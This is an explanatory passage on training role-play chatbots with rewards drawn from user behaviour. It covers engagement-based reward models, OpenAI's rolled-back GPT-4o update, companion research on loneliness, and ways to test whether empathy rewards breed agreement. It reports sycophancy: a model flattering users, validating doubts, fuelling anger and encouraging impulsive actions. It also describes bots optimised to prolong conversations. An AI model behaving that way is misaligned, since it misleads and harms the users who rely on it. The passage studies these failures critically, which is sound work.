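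### Rewards from what users do

Some developers train reward models on data from users instead of hired raters. An early example is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), by Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs a platform for chatbot characters. They trained a reward model on labels drawn automatically from users' behaviour. For each message, the chatbot wrote several replies, and the platform discarded the low-scoring ones. In trials on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and more than 30% more users came back.

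These labels cost almost nothing and come from the people the chatbot is for, in conversations with characters they chose, whereas hired raters read somebody else's conversation. But a longer conversation may mean that the user is delighted, lonely, or unable to get a straight answer. Reply C, about ferries leaving, would probably end the conversation, but a kind and sensible suggestion that the traveller get some sleep might end it too. A reward for length would give both replies low scores, and would give higher scores to a Mara who ends every reply with a question.

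On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* describes replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the added reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

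OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. The update was to an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people, not a fictional character, but it is relevant to role-play because the users' approval was real, and even a model that predicted their clicks perfectly would have scored the update highly.

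### The case for empathetic companions

Discouraging warmth altogether would also take away comfort, which is one of the main things people want from these characters. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In another experiment, lasting a week, the companion reduced loneliness repeatedly. Much of the benefit came from feeling heard, which is close to what CharacterBench's empathy scale is meant to measure.

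A week is too short to reveal dependence, and a user could feel relief after each conversation while gradually seeing less of other people. Still, the findings give developers a reason to reward empathy, provided they don't reward agreement as if it were empathy. Mara can recognise that the traveller is upset without saying that everything will be fine. She can put out the second cup and tell the traveller that they will probably miss the ceremony but could be there for the dancing.

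Developers could test whether an empathy reward teaches a chatbot to give in to sad users who are mistaken. They could write the same mistaken belief into two messages, one neutral and one sad, and compare the chatbot's answers before and after reward training to see if it now agrees more often with the sad one. The developer of a companion app could also ask users some weeks later how they are and whether they are glad they spent time with the chatbot, since raters' scores and conversation length can't show either.
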